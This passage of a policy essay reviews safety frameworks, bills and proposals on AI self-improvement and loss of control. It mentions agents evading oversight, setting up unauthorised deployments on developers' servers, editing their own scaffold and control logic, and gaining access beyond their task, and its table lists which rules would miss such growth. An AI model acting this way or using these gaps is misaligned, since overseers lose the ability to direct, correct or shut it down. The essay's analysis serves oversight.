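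OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under its policy for hacking ability, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the United States this promise is voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such promises in several companies' policies in 2025, but companies can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in August OpenAI said it would revise its framework.

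The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code treats self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes of loss of control rather than as a separate category.

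OpenAI has published a separate framework to show how it meets the code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework applies mainly to models the company has released, but OpenAI says it also covers some internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes what a model can do, or if new integrations increase the risk. A new tool could count as an integration, but it is less clear whether six months of an agent's own notes would.

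The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to define the boundary more directly. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Looking at configurations is promising because it distinguishes an agent with lasting memory and permission to edit its own scaffold from the same model without them. But a boundary based on recursive self-improvement would still leave out an agent that learns about rivers or hospitals and never helps to build another model.

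At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and other scientists proposed the broadest of these rules, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It is the only one that directly covers an agent improving its own memory or tools, and the hardest to apply. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. It also warns that agents could set up unauthorised deployments on their developer's own servers, as in Cotra's path, and recommends tools that detect agents misusing computing power.

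In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. It would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California's governor has ordered state officials to pursue a kill switch for frontier models and test it regularly. In Britain, members of Parliament have proposed last-resort powers to shut down data centres, though the government had not endorsed the idea when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* appeared.

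### Proposals to slow development

Other proposals would slow development before such a system exists. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter doesn't specify when those means should be used. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Amodei argued in September that companies must slow the rate at which they make more capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

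Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules.

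The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, three times as long as Cotra's forecast for rogue deployments.

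Critics see these calls as regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Platformer reports that investors make this complaint and that some also fear for open-source AI. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

The charge is worth taking seriously because a company that is ahead gains if others find it harder to catch up, and large firms can better afford assessments and outside tests. But how far it holds depends on the rule. A wait before using a much stronger model would mainly restrict the companies that have one and give rivals time to close the gap, while a licence that every developer needed would make it harder for rivals to catch up. A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad, but it is a good reason to have someone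 else write the details and check the company's figures.

### If agents improve without a new model

Most of these rules apply when a company trains, releases or starts to use a model. An agent that improves through its memory and tools may do so without any of these steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its scaffold over 80 rounds in about two weeks. At that rate, the scaffold around an existing model could go through about 340 to 510 rounds during Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

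| Rule or proposal | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds | Memory and tools that make AI research much faster | Agents that accumulate skills for other work |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | New integrations that increase risk | Notes that build up between reviews |
| Scientists' ban on unapproved self-improvement | Any improvement an agent makes to itself without approval | Little in principle, but nobody has defined approval |
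| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI research that becomes too fast | Agents that learn rapidly in other fields |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model, before it helps to build another | Gains an existing model makes during the wait |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Harm to others, however the agent learned to cause it | Growth that evaluators can't see when they test the model alone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A dangerous system that a large company controls | Copies and tools that the company doesn't control |

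Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. Evaluators inside a company could test an agent with its accumulated files attached, and a limit on capability growth could apply to the result. Liability already has an advantage here because a court doesn't need to decide whether the harmful ability came from the weights or from a folder of notes. But liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and compensation can't undo every kind of harm.

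A rule that required approval for every saved improvement would cover too much. A coding assistant that notes its user's preferred layout has, in a small way, improved itself without approval. Asking a person to approve each note would make memory nearly useless, and people who approve thousands of harmless notes soon stop reading them. A narrower rule could require approval only when an agent gains a new account, starts something that will outlast its run, or changes its own control logic. In the river example, the laboratory would have had to approve the connection to the reservoir, and someone might have asked why a forecasting program needed the right to change the schedule. But the rule would not have required approval for the note describing the snowfall data as useless.
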